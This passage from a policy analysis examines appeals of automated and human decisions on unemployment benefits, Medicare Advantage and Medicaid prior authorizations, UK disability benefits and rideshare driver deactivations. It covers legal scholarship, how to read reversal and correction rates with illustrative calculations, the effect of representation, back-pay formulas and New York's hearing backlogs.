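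Mistakes the referee misses are hard to correct later. If a draft misstates what a witness said and the referee signs it, the misstatement becomes an official finding. The claimant can appeal to the state's board of review and then to court, but Nevada courts generally accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

In 2024, Nevada publicly justified the tool mainly by its speed, which doesn't show whether the decisions are right. To make it possible to judge the tool, the state would have to publish how often referees change the outcome of a draft, and whether the board reverses decisions drafted by the tool more often than ones referees wrote themselves. The state could also have referees record a provisional outcome before they see the draft. If they then switch to the software's answer much more often than they reject it, someone can examine those cases to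 see whether the software corrected a referee's mistake or led the referee to make one.

Software can assist with appeals without proposing an outcome. The US Social Security Administration uses a program called Insight to look for possible errors in draft disability decisions, according to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report for a federal advisory agency. For example, it can flag a draft that says a claimant can do a job whose demands conflict with limitations listed elsewhere in the draft. A false alarm takes the judge a few minutes to check, whereas a wrong draft ruling can make the claimant lose the appeal. The judge still has to look for errors the program does not flag.

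### Whether a person is needed at all

Because reviewers can be so unreliable, some legal scholars doubt that people should have a right to a human reviewer. Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on society. He concludes that none justifies the right in general. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found far fewer. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. He thinks this would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better than a right to a human decision.

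A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted thing happens. Among people with a 90 percent score for ineligibility, nine in ten should be ineligible. If an agency cuts off 1,000 people with that score, 100 of them are eligible even though the program is perfectly calibrated, and each of them needs a way to show that. A well-calibrated score can still be wrong about Ana because of her missing apartment number. Calibration, like an error rate, cannot be checked from one person's file, so Huq's proposal is most useful as a duty that can be enforced through audits and class actions, in addition to an individual appeal.

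Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) argues that agencies can satisfy due process with machine learning, because the Mathews test may favor an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials at a lower cost. Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) adds that critics should compare software with real officials, who are inconsistent, tired and sometimes prejudiced, rather than with an ideal judge.

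That comparison is fair, but people still need a way to appeal. A program that is more accurate on average still makes mistakes, and under *Mathews* a court must also consider how much a further safeguard would reduce them. Software errors are also likely to follow a different pattern. If 100 caseworkers each occasionally misread a rule, their mistakes are scattered, and a claimant may do better with another official. A program with the misreading built in repeats the mistake for everyone in the same situation, and running it again gives the same wrong answer. Coglianese could reply that a repeated mistake is easier to fix once found, which is true, but somebody outside the program has to find it.

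Other scholars think that being judged by a person matters even if it does not improve accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. Unlike a program, an official deciding whether to stop someone's rent support could one day depend on the same support.

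In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), ordinary people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave reasons that people could understand, and it seemed to come mostly from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough. This suggests that much of what people want from a human judge is careful attention to their case. The finding doesn't refute Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose argument is about how citizens should treat each other rather than how fair a procedure feels. But following their argument would harm a claimant who had to wait a year without income for a person to become available.

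Huq suggests that the real disagreement is about when people should be involved, since people always design the software. Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes supervision before a system is used, while it runs, and after it produces a result, and finds that countries combine these differently. Germany allows an agency to fully automate a decision only when the law leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Britain has no general rule that a person must take part in every decision, but under its common law there should be enough oversight to keep decisions fair, for example through sampling or a human appeal. In the United States, the Trump administration cut back the human oversight that the Biden administration had recommended. PPC Land reports that the European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 to state that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

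Germany's distinction is useful for appeals too. If a claimant says the program added up their income wrongly, a second, separately written program can check the sum more reliably than a tired official. If the claimant says they missed an appointment because they were in the hospital, or that a passenger lied about them, someone has to hear the account, decide whether to believe it and perhaps make a phone call. Language models may become good at some of this work, but an agency that uses one still needs a person the claimant can reach when the model fails to interpret their account correctly.

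## Who appeals, who wins, and how many errors are corrected

A reviewer can correct only the cases that people bring. The *correction rate*, the share of all wrong decisions that someone eventually puts right, therefore depends on what happens before a review as well as on the review itself. For people who wrongly lose a benefit or an account, it is roughly

correction rate = share who get a usable notice × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

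| Invented figures | Usable notice | Appeal | Win | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 75% | 12% |
| Every notice is usable | 100% | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Every wronged person who appeals wins | 80% | 20% | 100% | 16% |
| Half appeal | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Half appeal and slightly more win | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |

In the starting case, three-quarters of the wronged people who appeal win, yet the agency corrects only 12 percent of its errors. If every wronged person who appealed won, it would correct 16 percent. If instead half of all wronged people appealed, it would correct 30 percent. The appeal rate makes more difference because it starts as the lowest of the three rates.

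The formula leaves out corrections that need no appeal. HMRC, for example, asked for proof from every family whose Child Benefit it had suspended, and eventually settled nearly all the cases. It probably corrected most of its errors, although some of the families it found ineligible may have been eligible but never replied.

Agencies seldom publish what the formula requires. They may publish a *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn, but this covers everyone who appealed, including people the agency was right to cut off. If *a* is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, *r* the reversal rate and *e* the error rate, then

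correction rate = a × r ÷ e

as long as every reversal corrects a real mistake. Appeal records supply *a* and *r*. They cannot supply *e*, because nobody has checked the decisions that people left unchallenged.

### What Medicare Advantage appeals can and cannot show

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which older and disabled Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. For many treatments, a doctor must first get the insurer's approval, called *prior authorization*. The national figures count both denials and appeals, unlike most records of automated decisions. However, a refusal is not the same as losing coverage, and the figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

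Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. In 2023, 11.7 percent of denials were appealed, and 81.7 percent of those were at least partly overturned, according to the American Hospital Association's news item *KFF* (2025).

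Appeals overturned about 380,000 denials in 2024, or 9.3 percent of all denials, while some 3.6 million went unchallenged. The share of wrong denials that appeals corrected depends on how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | Error rate for all denials | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 51% |
| 25% | 31% | 30% |
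| 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 80.7%, the same as appealed ones | 81% | 11.5% |

The first row is implausible because it requires every wronged patient to have appealed. The last is probably too pessimistic, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The remaining range is still very wide, and more appeal data of the same kind would not narrow it. Narrowing it would require examining a sample of the unappealed denials, as Michigan eventually did with its automated findings of unemployment fraud.

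An overturned denial also isn't always the insurer's mistake, because a doctor may have left out a test result at first and supplied it on appeal. The justices in *Mathews* had a similar reason for not relying on reversal rates.

A federal rule now requires insurers to publish some of these figures for other kinds of coverage. The first data, for 2025, came from 14 companies covering about 71 million people, according to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers. Appeals were again rare. Reviewers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent in plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*.

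Medicaid insurers lose fewer appeals than Medicare Advantage insurers, but not necessarily because their decisions are more accurate. Medicaid patients may have less help gathering medical records, or the people who review their appeals may be stricter. The drop in Medicare Advantage from about 81 to 67 percent is also hard to interpret, because the older figures came from KFF's analysis of data insurers submitted to the federal government and the newer ones came from data major insurers published themselves.

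### Appeals over British disability benefits

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people in the UK with extra living costs. In April 2026, 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Officials decide claims after an assessment. Someone who disagrees with the decision must first ask the government department to reconsider it and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

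Many people stop after the first of these steps. Of the claimants who asked the department to reconsider an initial decision made between April 2020 and March 2025, 33 percent went on to appeal. Some of the others had already got what they wanted, but some had lost and gave up. In 21 percent of the appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favor before the hearing. Tribunal hearings overturned 3 percent of all the initial decisions.

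Claimants who reach a hearing usually win. Of the 31,000 benefit appeals of all kinds that tribunals closed between April and June 2026, 65 percent went to a hearing, and claimants won 60 percent of those, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026*. PIP claimants win more often than most. They won 64 percent of their hearings in a quarter in late 2025, compared with 48 percent for claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, according to Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*.

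The 3 and 64 percent figures can mislead in the same ways as the 3.3 and 58.6 percent that the two sides cited in *Mathews*. A minister could quote the 3 percent to argue that officials are nearly always right, and a campaigner could quote the 64 percent to argue that they are usually wrong. The 3 percent is also a share of a total that includes claimants who got everything they asked for and had nothing to appeal.

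Better evidence about people who do not appeal may soon come from Britain, where new benefit appeals in April to June 2026 were 55 percent higher than a year earlier. If the extra appellants win about as often as earlier ones did, many people who would not have appealed before probably had good cases. For example, suppose hearings rise from 20,000 to 31,000 and the share that claimants win falls from 60 to 58 percent. Claimants' wins would rise from 12,000 to 17,980, so the extra 11,000 hearings would have produced 5,980 wins, a success rate of 54 percent.

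It is too early to do this with the real figures. Appeals take around eight months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*, so most hearings that spring were for appeals lodged before the latest increase. More people may also be appealing because officials are making more decisions, or worse ones, in which case the new appellants would differ from the people who previously did not appeal.

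### Success rates for drivers, from 4 to 90 percent

Under Seattle's 2021 ordinance, the Drivers Union ran a center that helped Uber and Lyft drivers challenge deactivations. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analyzed about 1,400 of the center's cases from July 2021 to January 2023. About 80 percent of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). These drivers waited a median of 111 days.

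That median covers only drivers who got their accounts back. The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, which covers the first six months, gives a much lower figure for the same center, with 140 accounts restored among 479 represented drivers, or 29 percent. The median helps explain this lower figure, because if a successful case typically takes nearly four months, many of the cases from that period were still open when the union counted.

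Lyft called the study's method flawed because it covered only the center's cases and not drivers who asked the company for a review in other ways. The criticism is fair if someone applies the 80 percent figure to all deactivated drivers. But the center's cases weren't necessarily easy, since a driver whom Lyft reinstated after one email had no reason to go there.

When a ride-hailing company deactivates a driver in Chicago, the city suspends the license the driver needs to work for any ride-hailing app. The city did this to 20,659 drivers from 2019 to 2024, according to NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless*. Only 3.7 percent of them, or about 760, got their licenses back. The total has since passed 30,000, and the share reinstated is still below 4 percent, according to Walk-Morris's 2026 article in The American Prospect.

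The 3.7 percent is a share of all removed drivers, including those who never appealed, those who deserved to lose their licenses, and those who found other work. An 80 percent success rate on appeal, like that of the center's cases in Seattle, would produce this figure if 4.6 percent of removed drivers appealed (0.046 × 0.8 = 0.037). The city's figures do not show whether few drivers appeal or many appeal and lose.

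Two organizations in New York City give very different figures for how often deactivated drivers get their accounts back. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed 341 deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analyzed the answers. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that 95 percent of the 154 who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98 percent of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal and gets part of its funding from Uber, responded that it had won back more than 4,000 accounts in the previous year, "90% of all cases opened."

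The guild suggested that the survey's organizers had fallen for some kind of fraud, and called the alliance an association of taxi owners. The alliance considers the guild a company union. Lyft said that the survey "isn't grounded in reality." Uber told Wishnia that it could not confirm the guild's figure of 4,000 and that the number might include drivers who had lost their accounts more than a year earlier.

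Uber's figures make the guild's total hard to interpret. Uber said it permanently deactivated fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025 (Khafagy 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*). With roughly 80,000 drivers in the city, that is at most 1,600 in six months, or about 3,200 a year. If the previous year was similar, the guild won back more accounts than Uber permanently closed, which is possible only if its cases also included old deactivations, Lyft accounts or blocks that Uber does not count as permanent.

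The survey has the opposite problem. A driver who is back at work has less reason to answer a survey about deactivation than one who is still locked out, so the 95 percent probably understates how many appeals succeed. Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) gives some idea of how much this matters, because it surveyed current as well as former drivers in California. Two-thirds of its 810 respondents had lost access to an app at some point, often only temporarily. Of the deactivated Uber drivers, 10 percent had appealed successfully, 9 percent had appealed and heard nothing, and 9 percent had received a reply but felt that Uber had not seriously considered their appeal. If those three groups include everyone who appealed, about 36 percent of appeals succeeded.

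This survey isn't representative either, as its organizers acknowledge, because drivers with a bad experience may have been more willing to take part. But it could include drivers who had already returned, and the success rate among appellants was several times New York's.

Another survey, in *Driven Out By AI* by the advocacy group Action Center on Race and the Economy, covered 727 drivers across the United States who had all lost an account in the past five years. The group describes a "broken appeals process" that leaves drivers dealing with chatbots. Because the survey included only drivers who had lost an account, it can help show how drivers experience an appeal, but not how often companies deactivate drivers or how often those decisions are wrong.

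### How all these figures can be true

Suppose platforms remove 10,000 drivers. A drivers' group takes on 500 with lapsed paperwork and gets 450 of them back. Another 500, whom passengers have accused of misconduct, appeal alone, and 25 succeed. The remaining 9,000 never appeal. The group can truthfully report a 90 percent success rate, a survey of the drivers who appealed alone would find 5 percent, and a city that counts everyone would find that fewer than 5 percent of drivers returned. (All these numbers are invented.)

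Part of the difference comes from who may appeal. Khafagy reports that the review panel the guild developed with Uber is not open to drivers accused of crimes on the job, such as theft or assault. Those cases are among the hardest to win, so excluding them raises the success rate. Other drivers may never find a way to appeal. In the California survey, 40 percent of deactivated Uber drivers said the company had not given them enough information about how to appeal. Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company does not provide the appeals process that California law requires, according to Wallace (2026), in *USA*.

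The groups that help drivers also choose their cases. Of the 2,962 drivers who used the Seattle center in its first six months, many wanted help with something else, such as unemployment insurance. The union identified 560 unwarranted deactivations among them and represented 479 drivers, so the success rate is for cases the union already considered good. In Idaho, 62 percent of reconsidered disability budgets went up, and that share may be high for a similar reason.

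Paperwork problems raise the reinstatement numbers further. A spokesperson for the guild told Wishnia that companies often "permanently" deactivate drivers over a late vehicle inspection or a missing license document, then reinstate them once they fix the problem. The spokesperson said false accusations by passengers are harder to disprove, although video from the car can help. Reinstating a driver who has renewed an expired document solves a real problem for the driver, but it may not correct a mistake by the company.

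Paperwork does not fully explain the result in Seattle, however. Over half of the center's cases concerned minor issues, such as an expired license or a scanned copy sent instead of an original, and about 44 percent concerned safety. Even if drivers won every minor case, they must also have won more than half of the safety cases to reach 80 percent overall (56 + 0.55 × 44 ≈ 80), assuming both sets of figures cover the same drivers.

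It is also not always clear which cases count as paperwork. One Seattle couple had bought a $50,000 car so that they could both drive. A mechanic wrote the wrong model year on the inspection form, and the company deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents." They got a corrected form and appealed, but the company said its decision was final. The union's table for that year lists only 0.6 percent of cases as alleged fraud and 18.2 percent as documentation issues, so the union probably counted this case as a documentation issue, though a company might record it as fraud.

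Alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20 percent of driver deactivations in Chicago in 2024, almost 32 percent in 2025 and more than 41 percent in early 2026, ABC7 Chicago found in city data. The data do not show how many of the accusations were true, and more drivers may be using forged documents. But if a company records a mismatched name as fraud, the driver has to prove their honesty in a case that should be easy to resolve, and in Washington State the case might not qualify for an appeal at all.

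| Figure | What it is a share of | Main reason it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% got back (Seattle) | Drivers the union helped | The union chose cases it thought were unwarranted |
| 3.7% got back (Chicago) | All removed drivers | Includes drivers who never appealed or were rightly removed |
| 5% got back (New York survey) | 154 surveyed drivers who appealed to Uber | Drivers back at work had less reason to answer |
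| 90% got back (Independent Drivers Guild) | Cases the guild opened | May include many paperwork problems and old cases |
| 10% appealed successfully (California survey) | All surveyed drivers deactivated by Uber | Includes temporary blocks and drivers who never appealed |

None of these is a correction rate, because nobody has established how many of the deactivations were wrong.

### Early results in Seattle and Australia

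Seattle's newer law, for delivery and other app-based workers, could eventually fill part of this gap. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 249 workers asked the city about the law. City staff helped more than 30 get reactivated and made companies repeat the deactivation process properly in more than 20 instances, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards. These figures don't give a success rate, since some of the 249 may only have wanted information. More than 30 workers got their accounts back immediately after the city opened an online complaint form, according to the office's *2025 Year in Review*. Such quick results suggest that some companies could not justify the deactivations.

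The Seattle Office of Labor Standards says companies have had to send the city records on deactivations every three months since July 2025. With the total number of deactivations, the city could calculate what share of them workers challenge. If it also examined a random sample of unchallenged deactivations, it could estimate what share of errors are corrected. Its investigators could not do this before June 2027, when they may start examining companies' reasons for deactivating workers.

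Since February 26, 2025, some platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. The number of claims seems to be small. Fair Work Mate, a website that summarizes decisions, lists one with the case number UDE2026/146, which suggests that workers had filed at least 146 claims in 2026 by the time that one was filed. Employees filed 4,841 unfair dismissal claims in the last three months of 2025, according to the Commission's *Quarterly report, 2nd quarter 2025-26*, though there are far more employees than platform workers.

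Some claims end before anyone considers whether the deactivation was fair. The commission dismissed one because the driver had lost his account in 2020, before the law applied, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). It dismissed another because the worker had not completed the form, paid the fee or answered its messages, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by Simarjot Kaur* (2026). Counting these as losses would lower the drivers' success rate without showing whether Uber's decisions were fair.

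Some drivers have won on the merits, including one whom three passengers had accused of speeding while using his phone. Uber said its records showed him driving at 89 kilometers an hour in a 40 zone. The commissioner, Stephen Crawford, ordered Uber to take him back (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). The passengers had not testified, and Uber had not supplied enough raw driving data to support its figures or told the driver enough about the complaints for him to respond properly. Crawford also gave weight to the driver's clean record over 6,000 trips. Uber appealed, arguing that Crawford had judged the driver's credibility on paper without hearing him in person and had downplayed the risk to passengers.

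Here reversal rates are hard to interpret because proof is missing, rather than paperwork. Crawford concluded from incomplete evidence that the driver was unlikely to have driven dangerously. When a company has to justify a deactivation, it may sometimes lose a case it should have won. That can be a reasonable tradeoff for protecting innocent drivers, but it means that a driver's win does not always correct an error.

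### Whether a representative changes the result

The researchers in the Seattle study did not randomly assign representation to drivers, so they could not rule out that represented drivers had stronger cases. People still often cite the study's figures when arguing that drivers need representation, and Schwartz told Yoon-Hendricks that the study showed how important representation is.

Represented drivers can win more often than unrepresented drivers even if representation has no effect, because the two groups may bring different kinds of cases. In a hypothetical example, drivers win 80 percent of paperwork cases and 20 percent of misconduct cases, with or without a representative. If paperwork cases make up 90 percent of represented cases but only 30 percent of unrepresented ones, represented drivers win 74 percent of their cases overall and unrepresented drivers win 38 percent.

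Comparing drivers deactivated for the same reason would help, but those who seek help may also be more persistent or have better evidence. The study's racial comparison is uncertain for a similar reason. Companies had deactivated white drivers and drivers of color at similar rates, but drivers of color got their accounts back more often. The researchers interpret this to mean that companies more often removed drivers of color over problems that could be resolved. But white drivers with easy cases may instead have solved them without the center.

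Seattle introduced the right to arbitration at the same time as the center that represents drivers. So even a perfect comparison with earlier years would not separate the effect of having a representative from the effect of being able to take Uber to a neutral arbitrator. A company may settle only with drivers who can go to arbitration, whether or not they have a representative.

People with representatives may win more often because their cases were stronger to begin with. Randomized trials avoid this problem, and two from Massachusetts reached different results. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak randomly chose which people contesting decisions about unemployment benefits would be offered representation by Harvard law students. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, and it made their cases take longer. Some people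 without an offer found a representative elsewhere, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

The other trial, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013), concerned evictions. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help. A plausible reason the two trials' results differed is that officials at unemployment hearings ask questions to bring out the facts, while a tenant in court has to know which defenses to raise. If so, representation should matter most when the reviewer does little to draw out the facts, as in the internal appeals many drivers report, where nobody calls them and the company does not specify what they did wrong.

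Several Chicago-area drivers failed to get their Uber accounts back on their own but succeeded after a television station asked the company about them, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Uber had flagged Moises Butron's new license as fraudulent because it arrived without the middle initial on his old one. Valorie Maloney had updated hers to show her married name. Joe Covington had been trying since 2022 to answer a claim that he had altered the dates on an inspection document, and was still emailing Uber a month or two before it reinstated him.

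In these cases the same driver got a different result when someone else asked, so the drivers probably did not succeed only because they were more persistent or honest than others. Uber conceded that human reviewers had made the errors, although it said that Covington had been banned under earlier policies. But reporters choose sympathetic people with clear documents, and Uber had a reputation to protect. The cases show that an appeal can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits, but a union representative might not get the same result without media attention.

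The Australian cases are too few and too different to settle the question. The Transport Workers' Union represented the driver accused of speeding, who won. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that another Uber driver lost in Australia's Federal Court in November 2026. The court found that his AI-assisted arguments disclosed no *jurisdictional error*, a mistake serious enough to make a decision legally invalid. It did not decide afresh whether he deserved to lose his account, so his defeat is not evidence that he did.

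An organization with more requests than it can handle could learn much more if it chose among equally urgent cases by lottery and followed everyone, including the people it turned away. It would have to count the drivers who gave up as well as those who lost. It would also need to report results separately for each type of accusation, because an average could hide a large effect in misconduct cases if the effect in expired-document cases was small.

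Such a study should also measure how many people appeal, which the Massachusetts unemployment trial could not do because everyone in it had already sought help with a case. Representatives may make the most difference by getting more people to appeal. The Drivers Union's staff called hundreds of drivers every week and worked in 14 languages, so they probably reached people who would not have appealed on their own. In the first table's invented example, raising the share who appeal from 20 to 50 percent corrects two and a half times as many errors, even if representatives don't improve anyone's chance of winning.

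## What a successful appeal restores, and the capacity to hear appeals

Getting more people to appeal corrects more errors only if someone has time to hear the appeals. Even then, a late correction may leave much of the harm in place, because a person can lose an apartment before winning back a benefit or an account.

### What a winner gets back

In a complete remedy, the agency or company restores the benefit or account, pays for the time the person went without it, adds interest, corrects the false record, and compensates the person for losses that followed, such as an eviction or a missed treatment.

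| Remedy | US government benefits | Rideshare work in Washington State |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Yes, if the person still qualifies | Yes |
| Back payment | Usually, though food aid normally goes back no more than a year | Yes, by an agreed formula |
| Interest | Rarely | 12 percent a year in the union's calculations |
| Correction of the record | Sometimes, as part of the new decision | No specific rule in the deactivation statute |
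| Losses that followed | Almost never | No separate award, though Seattle's earlier ordinance allowed extra damages |

Federal Medicaid rules require a state that loses an appeal to make corrective payments back to the date of its mistake. The payments can cover old medical bills but cannot undo a delay in treatment. People generally have to win retroactive payments through the agency's own appeals or in state court, because the US Supreme Court held in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) that the Eleventh Amendment stops federal courts from ordering a state to pay past benefits out of its treasury. A federal class action can therefore force a state to rewrite its notices without recovering the benefits its members already lost.

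Compensation for further losses is even harder to get. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), three people had lost Social Security disability benefits and later won them back with full back pay. They sued the officials responsible, seeking damages for having gone without food, shelter and other necessities in the meantime. The Supreme Court accepted that back pay did not make up for this, but refused to allow the claim because Congress had created an elaborate appeals system that did not include such damages. Britain's tax authority pays some compensation for further losses after its mistaken Child Benefit suspensions, but its payments up to April 2026 averaged about £63.

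Correcting the record takes little effort and is easy to forget. If an official restores a benefit but leaves the false entry in the database, the next automated check may flag the person again. The entry may also have reached other organizations. In Chicago, for example, a driver whom Uber reinstates still cannot work until the city lifts its suspension. European law is stricter. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and an organization must normally pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to.

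### Calculating a driver's lost wages

Washington has the most developed method for paying deactivated drivers. It began with Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125976* (2019), which entitled a driver who won to unpaid compensation plus 12 percent annual interest. City rules based the compensation on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. The statewide system that took over in 2023 leaves the details to each company and the Drivers Union. Under Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.300 Transportation network companies*, an appeals panel can award back pay using a formula that both sides have agreed on, and the union still uses the 12-week average:

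award = (earnings in the previous 12 weeks ÷ 84) × days locked out + interest

Suppose a driver named Dawit earned $10,080 in the 12 weeks before a company deactivated him, and was locked out for 100 days. His daily average is $120 ($10,080 ÷ 84), so he lost $12,000. The formula divides by 84 because it counts every calendar day, including his days off. Dividing by the 60 days he worked would give $168, and multiplying that by 100 calendar days would overstate his loss by 40 percent.

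Interest adds little unless the company also pays late. The ordinance counts interest from the date each payment was first due, and Dawit would have earned the $12,000 gradually over the 100 days, so interest at 12 percent would add about $197. If the whole amount had been due on the first day, it would add about $395.

Seattle's 2021 rules also set a fallback of $200 a day, rising with inflation, for cases where the company neither provided the driver's earnings nor accepted the driver's own evidence of them. Under this fallback, Dawit would get $20,000 instead of $12,000, so the company would have a good reason to produce his records. But if a driver averaged $300 a day, the company would have a reason to withhold the records, because doing so would reduce the award from $30,000 to $20,000. Awarding the fallback or the driver's documented average, whichever is higher, would remove the incentive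 to withhold them.

The formula has other weaknesses. It counts what the company paid Dawit without subtracting what he spent on gas, so it may overstate his lost profit. It also undercompensates anyone who earned unusually little in the previous 12 weeks. The Seattle couple who lost their account over a wrong model year had planned to work extra shifts and still had to pay for their new car, but an average of past earnings would not count those shifts.

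Seattle's ordinance addressed this roughly by letting a panel add damages of up to twice the unpaid compensation. Dawit could have received as much as $36,000 plus interest, without having to prove that each missed bill resulted from the deactivation. The panel had to consider how culpable the company was and how persistent its violations were. A formula for back pay alone is quicker to apply, but it gives the same amount to a driver with savings and to one who was evicted.

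### How the union builds a case

*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union prepares these claims and what happened in an attempt to speed up the work. A driver can contact the union by phone, email or web form, or walk into its office. A field representative, often speaking the driver's language, interviews the driver for up to an hour about what happened and collects messages, emails and earnings records. Once the driver signs an authorization, the union's legal department asks the company why it deactivated the account. The two sides then negotiate, and if they cannot settle, the case goes to arbitration.

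Collecting earnings records slowed the work. Representatives photographed 12 weeks of statements on the driver's phone, and the legal team typed the figures into a spreadsheet. If a week was missing, they needed another appointment. Some drivers could not open their statements at all because the company had locked them out of the app. Washington law requires companies to keep downloadable receipts for each trip available for two years, but only through an app or website. A state could fix this by requiring the company to attach the last 12 weeks' earnings to the deactivation notice.

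FareShare is software that retrieves a driver's trip history through an outside data company and calculates the lost wages. It cut the time needed to collect the records from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time needed to write a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Drivers Union reported that the center represented 479 drivers in its first six months, with a staff of two paralegals, two full-time lawyers and two part-time lawyers. If every case had needed a report that took two and a half hours, the reports would have taken nearly 1,200 hours, more than half of what two full-time paralegals work in six months. At two minutes each, they would have taken 16 hours.

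The actual savings were smaller, because representatives kept taking screenshots. The union's lawyers wanted several kinds of evidence and did not yet fully trust the software. Over three months, 122 users connected 178 Uber and Lyft accounts, and 35 of those accounts (20 percent) failed to transfer their data. Most of the failures involved Uber. When a failure persisted, the lawyers sometimes gave up on the tool for that case. They had nobody on staff who could diagnose the problem.

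Drivers also had to trust the software with access to the account they were fighting for. Signing up sometimes triggered a security email from Uber showing a login from Chicago instead of Seattle, which frightened drivers who already feared being locked out. Their fear was reasonable. Gregory Hardin believes he lost his account because he logged in from a new phone. The university's consent form also required drivers to agree separately to share their data with the union, and some missed that step. Organizers wanted sharing to be the default, with a representative explaining it. That would save time, but a driver who urgently needs income may find it hard to refuse, and the researchers did not interview drivers about what they wanted.

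The data was also useful for checking the company's account. In one case, the company had left out a trip, and the lawyers used the recorded coordinates to show that it took place in Vancouver, Washington. A union that depends on the company for earnings records cannot easily find an omission like that.

By late 2024, the union had helped more than 1,400 drivers get reactivated and had recovered about $3.5 million, according to Rao and colleagues. That is about $2,500 per reactivated driver, or three weeks of Dawit's earnings, but drivers in an earlier study of the center waited a median of 111 days. The average suggests that drivers often recover much less than the formula would give someone who drives full-time. It does not prove that the settlements were unfair, because many drivers work part-time and some may have accepted less money to get back to work sooner. The Stand's *Drivers Union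 celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025) gives newer totals of nearly 2,000 drivers and more than $11.5 million, but that money also includes compensation for violations of labor standards.

### Benefit hearings that come years late

New York must decide an appeal of a cut to food stamps (SNAP) within 60 days of the hearing request, and an appeal of a cut to cash assistance within 90. On May 31, 2024, at least 53,425 decisions were overdue, according to state records summarized in *Matter of Salem v Guinn* (2025), a ruling by Judge Sara McGinty of the state trial court in Albany County. Of the people affected, 15,797 had waited more than a year and 2,084 more than three years.

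The state replied that it had hired more hearing officers and begun holding hearings by phone. Its overdue SNAP cases fell from 18,300 to 3,633 by May 2025. Progress on cash assistance is less convincing. The state stressed that this backlog dropped from 56,861 to 36,825 between January and May 2025, but it had been 35,125 a year earlier.

Delay harms even people who keep receiving benefits while they wait, because they must repay those benefits if they lose. Someone who gets $500 a month would owe $1,500 if they lost after three months and $9,000 if they lost after 18. Zaineb Salem, who brought the case, chose continued benefits because she had no other income, and the state rejected her appeal nearly a year and a half later, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *New York State Is Illegally Stalling on Food and Cash Aid Decisions*. Several plaintiffs said that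 the state would not let them stop the payments once they had asked for a hearing.

McGinty ruled on December 11, 2025, that the delays violated due process, whatever the hearings would have decided. She ordered the state to hold the overdue hearings immediately and to meet the 60- and 90-day limits in future. The state must also let people stop their continued benefits at any time, and it may not recover continued benefits that it paid after the deadline.

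The limit on repayment may be the most effective part of the order. The state had already missed its deadlines tens of thousands of times, so a judge's instruction to meet them may not change much. If the state can no longer recover money it pays after day 90, it has a financial reason to decide on time. But the limit does not help someone whose benefits stopped before the hearing, because the state saves money for as long as that person waits.

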